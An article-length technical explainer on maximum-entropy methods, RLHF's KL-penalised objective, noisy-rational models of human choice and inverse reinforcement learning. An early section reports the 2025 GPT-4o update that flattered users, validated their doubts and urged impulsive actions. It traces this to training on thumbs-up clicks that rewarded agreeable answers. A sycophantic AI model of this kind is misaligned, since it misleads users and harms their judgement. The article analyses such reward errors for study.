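# Maximum-Entropy Methods for Learning from Noisy and Imperfect Human Feedback

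## Errors in human feedback and the principle of maximum entropy

Maximum-entropy methods choose the most spread-out probability distribution consistent with the given information. In machine learning, researchers apply them to human feedback, meaning the demonstrations, ratings, comparisons and corrections from which an AI system or a robot learns what people want. Such feedback contains mistakes. People press the wrong button or favour answers that flatter them, and the system can misinterpret even good feedback. A spread-out distribution allows for these mistakes because it gives some probability to every explanation that the evidence has not excluded.

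This problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it although some of its expert testers felt it was slightly off.

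It is possible that almost none of those clicks were mistakes. People who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up probably enjoyed it. The problem was treating enjoyment as a measure of quality, and OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting the feedback correctly.

### Four sources of error

A random slip is an error with no preferred direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found examples in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. One annotator scored a response that merely repeated the prompt at 47 one time and 1 another, which looks like careless reading. A different annotator gave the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a routine offer of help, scores of 10, 50 and 100. This person probably had no preference for a slip to distort. Of 44 cases in which someone scored identical content at least 15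 points apart, the researchers attributed 25 to such "non-attitudes", answers with no opinion behind them. They had selected the 44 for being inconsistent, so the proportion does not show how common non-attitudes are across PRISM. Where errors are random, more data helps because mistakes in opposite directions cancel.

Systematic bias pushes answers in the same direction each time, so more data only increases the learner's confidence in the wrong conclusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful and that people prefer a fluent wrong answer. In the PluriHarms dataset, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for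 18.6% of prompts. These results are evidence against the assumption that unreliable annotators' ratings scatter evenly around the same average as everyone else's. They don't prove that the consistent annotators were right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better-trained model.

Misreading is the learner's error, because the person's signal is sound but the learner attaches the wrong meaning to it, as with the thumbs-up clicks. Ordinary words cause the same problem. If a company asks which response is more "helpful", one annotator may judge by how informative it is, another by emotional support, and a third by whether they could act on it. A learner that assumes they all meant the same thing will misread at least two of them. Asking each person again does not expose the problem, because each applies their own meaning consistently.

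Finally, people can disagree even when all of them report their wishes correctly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) distinguishes such disagreement from error when cleaning its data. It filters out logically inconsistent labels, but if two annotators prefer the same response and one grades the rejected response "normal" while the other grades it "bad", it treats the difference as legitimate.

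Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish sincere disagreement from mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled comparisons. Two annotators would agree about 80% of the time if every comparison had one right answer and each annotator independently missed it about 11% of the time. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but 11% of people sincerely preferred the less popular response in each comparison. A learner should discount the minority label if it is a mistake, but take it into account if it reflects a sincere preference.

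### From feedback to a policy

People can convey what they want by demonstrating a task, by comparing two attempts at it, or by correcting a machine while it works. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons are much easier to give than demonstrations, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences, usually relies on comparisons. In the pipeline that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model on good example responses. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, so that preferred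 responses tend to score higher. Finally, the developers adjust the policy, meaning the probabilities the language model assigns to responses, to increase the expected reward, with a penalty for moving far from a reference policy, typically the model from the first step.

The reward can be wrong even when no annotator has made a mistake. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces several models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. Training amplified this slight, unintended preference. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread to responses outside that personality.

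### Entropy and Jaynes's principle

A learner never observes a person's wishes directly. Usually, many probability distributions fit its evidence equally well. Choosing among them requires a rule, which in turn requires a measure of how concentrated a distribution is.

Entropy is that measure. For options i = 1, …, n with probabilities pᵢ, it is

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n options are equally likely. Claude Shannon introduced the measure into communication theory in 1948. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that the physicist Edwin Jaynes found Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and thought it as important to physics as Dirac's.

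In 1957 Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that agree with the available information. Any other choice would rule something out without evidence. If only the list of options is known, each option gets the same probability.

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, required the information used with the maximum entropy principle to be "testable", meaning that there is a definite procedure for checking whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "The average is 0.3" is testable. His example of untestable information is a report that someone named Jones "was very pleased" at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100. The report is evidence, especially for someone who respects Jones's judgement, but it does not single out a set of distributions. A good deal of human feedback is similarly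 untestable, and someone has to turn it into a number before the principle can be applied.

### Deriving the exponential distribution

Let each option have a reward rᵢ, a number for how much a person wants it, and suppose the only information is that the average reward equals R. The task is to maximise H(p) under two constraints, Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ = R. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown weight:

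L = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ + λ(Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ − R) + μ(Σᵢ pᵢ − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every pᵢ is zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 + λrᵢ + μ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives exp(μ − 1) × exp(λrᵢ). The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every option, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes it. The result is

pᵢ = exp(λrᵢ) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

This is the exponential or Gibbs distribution, and Z is its partition function. Solving d ln Z/dλ = R gives the value of the multiplier λ that makes the average equal R. Because entropy is strictly concave, the solution is the only maximum. The formula is also the noisy-rational model of human behaviour if we use it to describe someone choosing among the options, with λ measuring how reliably they pick the better one.

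Take three options worth 1, 0.5 and 0. With λ = 2 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other multipliers correspond to other averages:

| λ | Option worth 1 | Option worth 0.5 | Option worth 0 | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
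| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

Other distributions, such as probabilities of 0.79, 0 and 0.21, also have an average of 0.79. But the entropy of this one is only 0.51 nats, and it rules out the middle option without evidence.

A second argument for the higher-entropy answer relies on counting rather than modesty. Jaynes showed that the maximum-entropy distribution matches the set of frequencies that can arise in the greatest number of ways. Among records of 100 choices with an average reward of 0.79, one with 67, 24 and 9 choices of the three options can occur in more than five trillion times as many orders as one with 79, 0 and 21. Someone who knew only the average, and had no reason to think one sequence more likely than another, should expect something close to the first record.

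The maximum-entropy estimate may still be vague. In Jaynes's example of an impurity atom in a crystal, the only datum is an average of 0.3 for a quantity that ranges from −1 to 1. A related quantity that must lie between 0 and 1 then has an estimate of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is nearly useless as a prediction, as Jaynes says. The principle gives firm predictions only when the resulting distribution is sharply peaked, and a little feedback about a complicated wish will seldom produce such a distribution.

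### Starting from a reference policy

Often there is a reasonable starting distribution q, and treating all options alike would throw it away. The generalised principle then looks for the distribution that satisfies the constraints while staying as close to q as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

which is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. If q is uniform over n options, KL(p‖q) = ln n − H(p), so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the entropy. For a general q, the Lagrange calculation goes through as before with one extra factor:

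pᵢ = qᵢ exp(λrᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(λrⱼ)

The last step of RLHF has the same mathematical form. For a prompt x and possible responses y, with learned reward r(x, y) and reference policy π_ref, training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative for each response to zero, again with a multiplier μ for the sum of the probabilities, gives

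r(x, y) − τ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − τ + μ = 0

and therefore, as Liu and colleagues state it,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward, with 1/τ in place of λ. A large τ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged. As τ shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the responses with the highest learned reward. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the best policy does too, however high the reward.

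Suppose a reference policy assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the three options from the table, and let τ = 0.5, so that 1/τ is 2. The new probabilities are about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. Average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.53, at a KL divergence of 0.30 nats. With equal starting weights, the same multiplier gave the best option a probability of 0.67.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Developers instead approach the optimum through repeated small updates, commonly using proximal policy optimisation.

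Jaynes starts from a known average R and derives λ from it. RLHF uses the same algebra, but no evidence shows what average reward the policy ought to reach. An engineer chooses τ instead, and that choice determines the average. The closed form is exact in both cases, but Jaynes justifies his distribution on the grounds that it contains the known facts and nothing more, and that argument does not extend to the engineer's choice of τ.

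### What the answer depends on

Critics have long objected that the principle's results only reflect what its user puts in, starting with the constraints. In Jaynes's discussion of this point, Mr. A knows the averages of two quantities and Mr. B also knows the average of a third, so they arrive at different distributions although neither has reasoned badly. In the three-option example, A might know only that the average reward is 0.79 and assign probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If B also knows that people pick the middle option 10% of the time, B assigns 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16, which has a lower entropy of 0.75 nats.

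Jaynes held that the user must include everything relevant, but that failed predictions could be useful. If experiments keep contradicting the prediction, a constraint must be missing, much as wrong predictions of heat capacities once pointed physicists towards quantum theory. This is a fair reply in physics, where experiments can be repeated indefinitely, but a weaker one for human feedback, because nobody can independently measure what a person wants.

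Maximum entropy also requires a rule for turning data into constraints. The usual rule sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its sample average, though ten choices averaging 0.79 hardly establish a long-run average of exactly 0.79. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) shows that other rules lead to very different probabilities, and finds Jaynes's defence of the usual rule unsatisfactory. This is probably the most damaging form of the objection for feedback, because if the average comes from biased clicks, the method will produce the most even distribution consistent with a wrong average.

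The maximum-entropy distribution also depends on the starting weights, or base measure. With no constraint, three options each have probability 1/3, but if the middle option is listed twice, as two wordings of the same reply, its share becomes 1/2. Continuous quantities raise the same difficulty. If a car takes between one and two hours to cover 100 kilometres, equal weight on every travel time puts half the probability below 67 km/h, while equal weight on every speed puts half of it below 75 km/h. Jaynes acknowledged this dependence and introduced a further principle, based on a problem's symmetries, to settle the base measure in certain cases. In KL-penalised training, the base measure is explicit because it is the reference policy, but it may still be wrong.

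Some defenders of maximum entropy have argued that it is the only method of inference that meets basic consistency requirements. Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concludes that the proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and shows that a wider family of rules, based on Rényi entropies, satisfies the reasonable part of those requirements. Maximum entropy is therefore a well-motivated convention whose use has to be justified in each application.

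The principle of maximum entropy has three applications in learning from feedback. The first is modeling the person, where the options are what they might have done or chosen and the learner tries to infer the reward. The second is interpreting an unclear signal, such as a word or a push, where the options are its possible meanings. The third is choosing the policy, where the options are the machine's own outputs and keeping the policy close to the reference policy limits the damage from errors in the learned reward.

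## The noisy-rational model of a person and what it assumes

To learn a reward from someone's behaviour, a learner has to know how likely that behaviour would be under each candidate reward. The usual answer applies Jaynes's exponential distribution to the person, who picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

This is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. The rationality coefficient β is the earlier multiplier λ, which here measures how reliably the person picks better options. The model is still the standard one for human choice in RLHF, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), and developers usually treat β as a fixed number.

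### A person who falls short by a fixed amount

Herbert Simon argued that people rarely maximise. They settle for something good enough, which he called satisficing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turned this idea into a constraint. A perfect chooser would always obtain the highest available reward, r_max. Suppose a real person obtains d less than that on average, so that

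Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ = r_max − d

and suppose the learner knows nothing else about how they choose. This is a constraint on an average, so the Lagrange calculation applies with R = r_max − d. The distribution with the highest entropy is the noisy-rational model, and β is the multiplier that produces the right average.

Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β, because the average reward rises with β. The rate of increase equals the variance of the reward across the person's choices, which is positive unless all the options are equally good.

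For the same options worth 1, 0.5 and 0, an average reward of 0.79 is 0.21 short of the best option, which gives β = 2. A shortfall of 0.34 gives β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.04 gives β = 5. Random choice (β = 0) has a shortfall of 0.5, so someone with a larger shortfall would have a negative β.

The constraint is looser than Simon's idea. A person who accepts anything worth at least 0.5 and picks at random among the acceptable options has a shortfall of 0.25 and never takes the worst option. The noisy-rational model with the same shortfall has a β of about 1.67 and gives the worst option a probability of 0.12. A learner given the threshold would have to add it as a further constraint, and the exponential formula would no longer be the solution.

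### Choice set, grounding and rationality

The formula needs a list of options and a reward for each of them, and a lot of feedback comes with neither. Someone who switches off a robot has no menu in front of them, and a reward function scores trajectories, not button presses. Jeon and colleagues fill the gap with a general recipe. First, list the options the person was choosing among, which is the choice set C. Then specify a grounding ψ, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. With a value for β, the probability of choosing c is

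P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could stand for several trajectories, their expected reward takes the place of r(ψ(c)). The learner then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior probability for each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under it.

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
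| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Each trajectory stands for itself |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Pressing: the robot's motion so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the robot's whole planned trajectory |

For a comparison between two trajectories, the noisy-rational model gives the Bradley–Terry model. With β = 2, a person prefers a trajectory worth 1 to one worth 0.5 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)), or 0.73. The same formula applies to a demonstration, but its denominator has many more terms because the person implicitly chose the demonstrated trajectory over every other available one. A demonstration can therefore carry much more information than a comparison, but the learner has to guess what those alternatives were, and a wrong guess can lead to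 wrong inferences.

Suppose a robot has an off switch, and a learner thinks it equally likely that the person likes the robot's current plan (worth 1, against 0 for stopping) or dislikes it (worth −1). Under the noisy-rational model with β = 2, someone who likes the plan presses the switch with probability 0.12, and someone who dislikes it does so with probability 0.88. After a press, the learner therefore assigns a probability of 0.88 to the person disliking the plan. If the person leaves the switch alone, the learner assigns the same probability to the person liking it. If the learner instead assumed a perfectly rational person, one press would make it certain that the person dislikes the plan, and an accidental press would mislead it permanently.

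Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid if the pieces are independent given the reward. A learner can use the same model to ask for whichever type of feedback it expects to be most informative. In their simulations, the learner asked for demonstrations at first, when it knew little about the reward, and for comparisons later, to make fine adjustments.

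### Other routes to the same formula

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom, under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is available. Each option then has a positive weight vᵢ, and the person picks it with probability vᵢ/Σⱼvⱼ. Setting vᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) gives the noisy-rational model. This step adds no assumption if r is only a name for the logarithm of the weight, but it does if r has a separate meaning, such as an amount of money.

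Random utility theory puts the noise in the person's evaluation. They perceive option i as worth uᵢ = rᵢ + noise and pick the option with the highest perceived value. Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. With a suitable scale, the probability that uᵢ lies below some level u is exp(−t exp(βrᵢ)), where t = exp(−βu). Option i wins at level u if every other option lies below u. Multiplying these probabilities and adding up over all levels gives

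P(i) = ∫ exp(βrᵢ) exp(−t Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)) dt = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ)

with t running from zero to infinity. The difficulty is to say why anyone's noise should have this shape. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, find no clear economic or psychological justification for it. Nor can comparisons settle the question. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) proves that Gumbel noise is the only independent noise that reproduces Luce's axiom for choices among three options, whereas for pairs other distributions work too. RLHF mostly collects pairs.

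Economists often explain the noise without assuming that people make errors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which people always choose the best option, but their choices look random because an observer sees only part of the information behind them. The formula is the same, but its interpretation is very different. If a commuter takes a slow route to run an errand the observer doesn't know about, the detour reflects something the commuter wanted, and a learner that dismisses it as a mistake loses that information.

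Matějka and McKay offer a derivation of their own. Their chooser starts out unsure what the options are worth and can pay to find out. The cost is proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask. If each nat of information costs κ, the best strategy leads to choices with probabilities

P(i) = qᵢ exp(rᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(rⱼ/κ)

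where qᵢ is the overall probability of choosing option i, averaged over everything the options might have been worth. If the options look alike beforehand, all the qᵢ are equal and this is the noisy-rational model with β = 1/κ. Otherwise the formula has the same form as the KL-penalised policy, with the person's prior leanings in place of the reference policy. In the earlier example of a reference policy, the middle option ended up with the highest probability although the first was worth more. If those starting weights were a person's leanings, with κ = 0.5, a learner that fitted the plain model to their choices would conclude that they want the middle option most.

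Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, justify the noisy-rational model without a theory of the person. A forecaster announces probabilities q for the person's choice and loses −ln q(x) when the person chooses x. This is log loss, which developers also minimise when they fit a reward model to comparisons. An opponent then sets the person's true choice probabilities to anything consistent with the known average reward R. If the forecaster announces the noisy-rational distribution, the loss on option i is ln Z − βrᵢ, so the average loss is ln Z − βR whatever the opponent does. In the three-option example that is 0.83 nats. Any other announcement has a higher average loss when the opponent chooses the noisy-rational distribution, so announcing that distribution minimises the worst-case average loss. A forecaster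 who announced 0.79, 0 and 0.21 would suffer an infinite loss the first time the person took the middle option.

Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral on whether anyone should reason this way. They note that worst-case methods have their own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. Applying the argument to reward learning leaves a further gap, because the forecaster in this game already knows the rewards.

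### Ignorance or psychology

Grünwald and Dawid's game and the satisficing derivation concern what an observer should expect from limited information. Luce's axiom, Gumbel noise and costly attention are claims about people that may be false. Researchers often use the formula without saying which kind of justification they are relying on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry model "deliberately minimal" and useful because it gives a simple loss. On this view, researchers can use the model without believing that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

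The modest view is easy to defend for a single prediction but harder to defend when a learner infers rewards from choices, because the exact shape of the formula then determines how much each choice counts as evidence. The view also requires the model to include what its developers know about people. If they know that annotators favour long answers but leave that constraint out of the model, the learned reward will include the annotators' preference for length. In reward learning, the formula therefore works as a claim about people that data can contradict, even if its users intended it as a summary of what they don't know.

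### What the model predicts

With β fixed, errors become rarer as the difference in reward between the options grows. At β = 2, a person picks the worse of two options 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5, 12% when they differ by 1, and 2% when they differ by 2.

The satisficing derivation does not guarantee this, since it fixes β for only one choice set. When the three rewards in the example are multiplied by ten, keeping β at 2 means the person almost never errs, and the shortfall drops to about 0.0002. Keeping the shortfall at 0.21 instead lowers β to 0.64, and the person misses the best option 4% of the time. Using the same β for every question is an extra assumption. Matějka and McKay's theory supports it to a degree, because higher stakes justify gathering more information. But they note that a person with a fixed capacity for attention could not gather more. Annotators working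 through a quota of comparisons may be closer to that case. A dangerous flaw in a long answer can also matter a great deal and still be hard to spot.

The model also assumes that errors are independent, so evidence multiplies. In the off-switch example, one press shifts the odds towards dislike by a factor of 7.4, and three presses on separate occasions shift them by a factor of about 400. If the same misunderstanding caused all three presses, the right factor is still about 7.4. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) addresses this by putting the exponential distribution over whole policies instead of separate choices. Under this model, someone who makes a particular kind of error early in a task will probably make it again later, so the predictions adapt to the person's habits during the task. The model predicted human behaviour as well as models trained by imitation,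 with far less data.

Jeon and colleagues identified another way independence can fail. If a person switches a robot off when they could have corrected it, their choice not to correct it is also evidence, and interpreting the switch-off in isolation leaves that evidence out.

The model also assumes that people know what the options are worth, apart from noise. At β = 2, an annotator should prefer a correct answer worth 1 to a fluent wrong answer worth 0 in 88% of comparisons. But if the annotator thinks the wrong answer is worth 1.5, they will choose it 73% of the time, and the learner will score the wrong answer above the correct one.

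Finally, the model assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, so odds multiply along a chain. Someone who prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, must prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model therefore rules out cycles, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such cycles do occur when different attributes decide different comparisons.

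### Duplicates and the LESS model

Economists call this last property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960. In the standard version of his example, a traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. The company then adds a second bus that differs only in colour. Luce's axiom implies that the train's share falls from a half to a third, even though the second bus gives the traveller no real new choice. The objection does not apply to Matějka and McKay's model, in which someone who knows beforehand that two options are identical treats them as one.

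The same thing happens in the three-option example. If we add an exact copy of the best option, the exponentials at β = 2 become 7.39, 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The probability of choosing either copy is 0.80, up from 0.67 for the single option. The odds between each copy and the middle option have not changed, as the axiom requires, but the person now appears more reliable.

This matters for robots because trajectories form a continuum, in which almost every path has many near-copies. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) proposed dividing each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories:

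p(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

Here s measures how alike two trajectories are in features such as distance from an obstacle. It is highest when the features are identical and falls along a bell curve as they diverge. Similar trajectories share their weight, and if none resembles any other, the formula reduces to the noisy-rational model. The table applies the formula to the duplicate, and to a near-copy with half the similarity of an exact copy, assuming the other options resemble nothing else.

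| Model and options | Best option and any copy | Middle option | Worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational, three options | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Noisy-rational, best option copied | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| LESS, best option copied | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| LESS, near-copy of best option | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Duplicates distort inference as well as prediction. Suppose a learner is considering two hypotheses about three options: their rewards are either 1, 0.5 and 0, or 0, 0.5 and 1. A demonstration of the first option favours the first hypothesis by 7.4 to 1. If the choice set also contains a copy of that option, the noisy-rational model reduces the ratio to 4.8 to 1, although the person has done the same thing. LESS restores the ratio to 7.4 to 1. More generally, Bobu and colleagues explain that the noisy-rational model learns too little from demonstrations in crowded regions and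 too much from those in sparse ones.

They tested the prediction on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One group saw a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally short route to the right, and 47.5% of them chose left. Another group, of 37 people, saw the same left route alongside three similar routes on the right. The noisy-rational model predicted that the left share would fall to 23%, and LESS predicted no change. The observed share was 41%, which differed significantly from the noisy-rational model's prediction but not from LESS's.

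This is reasonable evidence against the noisy-rational model and weaker evidence for LESS, since a sample of 37 is too small to reveal a moderate error in LESS's predictions. The people who went right also favoured one of the three routes on that side, which neither model predicted.

The results with a robot arm were mixed. Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a mug, for instance while keeping it away from a laptop. An arm with seven joints has too many possible trajectories to list, so the learner uses a random sample, and its conclusions may depend on the sample. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from a single demonstration when the sample had 100 trajectories or fewer, but had no advantage with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the noisy-rational model was more consistent than LESS. Consistent conclusions can still be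 wrong, and the researchers couldn't measure accuracy because they didn't know the participants' true rewards. LESS also needs a list of the features by which people judge similarity, and that list may be wrong.

### How people choose in experiments

Direct tests of the model have had mixed results. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) tests whether people behave more like noisy maximisers or like exact followers of some simpler rule. For all but a few participants, approximate maximisation gave more focused information about what would be good for them than a perfect fit to any of the simpler rules. Most of the approximate fits also passed a check to rule out random choice. This supports the idea of noise around a stable preference, but it does not test the exponential form.

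*Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) tested Luce's version directly by having two students sort sounds of eight loudness levels into eight categories. Their answers departed substantially from Luce's model, especially when the payoffs favoured some answers over others. A rival model with logistic noise fitted their answers without significant departures. Two people judging loudness are weak evidence about annotators comparing essays, but the failure under biased payoffs may still be relevant because annotators also have incentives.

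The assumption that people know the true values is less accurate when they have to weigh evidence. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses experiments in which participants had to combine prior odds with new data. Across two versions of one experiment, the proportion who behaved like correct reasoners with added noise ranged from 32% to 77%. In another experiment it was 45%, but it was zero among the 30 participants in that experiment's online version. In the online version, 62% gave the prior too much weight and the rest gave the data too much. A logit model, with the same exponential form, still approximated people's decision rules well and forecast how their behaviour would change with the experiment's design, so the formula can evidently predict choices well without describing how people make them.

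Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, kept the formula and questioned what goes into it. When people compare two short segments of behaviour, most methods assume that they compare the sums of the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If V(s) is the most reward that anyone could still collect from state s, and nothing in the task is random, then

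regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end))

Suppose an agent trying to reach a goal receives a reward of −1 for every step. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, since it wasted two steps and added two more to the journey. With β = 1, the regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first segment 98% of the time.

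To compare the two models, the researchers taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid, with a reward of 50 dollars for reaching the destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. These payoffs gave them a known reward against which to test each model. They dropped participants who had misunderstood the task, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On held-out preferences, the average log loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the geometric average of the probabilities assigned to people's actual answers was about 0.57 for regret and 0.54 for summed reward. Regret predicted preferences better, but neither model predicted individual answers with much confidence.

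The choice of model had a larger effect on learning. With large sets of preferences, both models always led to a near-optimal policy, but with small sets the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the data only to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

Knox and colleagues also found a flaw in summed reward that more data cannot fix. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy. For example, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 changes the best policy from reaching the goal to avoiding it for ever. Regret does not have this problem, but it requires people to recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful in tasks they don't understand well. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences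 and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), points out that many projects still interpret real human preferences as judgements of summed reward.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, reject the whole family of models as too simple. They argue that feedback varies with a person's expertise and personality and with the setting, and that it changes as people learn or lose energy. A single fixed β captures none of this, which is why some methods estimate it for each person or situation. The paper is a list of research questions and contains no new data, so it establishes that the model is incomplete but not how much the omissions matter. Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that simple models persist because they keep learning tractable, and that more realistic models of people would probably make it harder.

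## Learning a reward from demonstrations that contain mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, searches for a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and the algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. IRL suits tasks such as driving, which most adults can do but few could write a reward function for.

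### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even flawless demonstrations don't uniquely determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every trajectory optimal. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which assigns each state a number and adds to each step's reward the next state's number minus the current state's. These additions cancel along a route except at its two ends, so every route between the same two places gains the same amount.

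In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that scaling or shaping the reward is harmless because it never changes the optimal policy. The harmful ambiguity is about situations the demonstrations don't cover. For example, if all the demonstrations are drives in dry weather, a reward function that penalises speeding on ice fits them just as well as one that doesn't.

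If a learner assumes that every demonstration is optimal, a single mistake can rule out every reward function except useless ones.

### Matching average features

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used Jaynes's principle to address both problems. They describe each trajectory ξ by a list of features f(ξ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum, r(ξ) = θ·f(ξ). The learner has to find the weights θ.

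It begins by averaging the features over all the demonstrations, which gives f̃, and requires its model of the demonstrator to have the same averages:

Σ P(ξ) f(ξ) = f̃

where the sum runs over all trajectories. Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 why this is a sensible target. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, two policies with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without knowing what the demonstrator wants.

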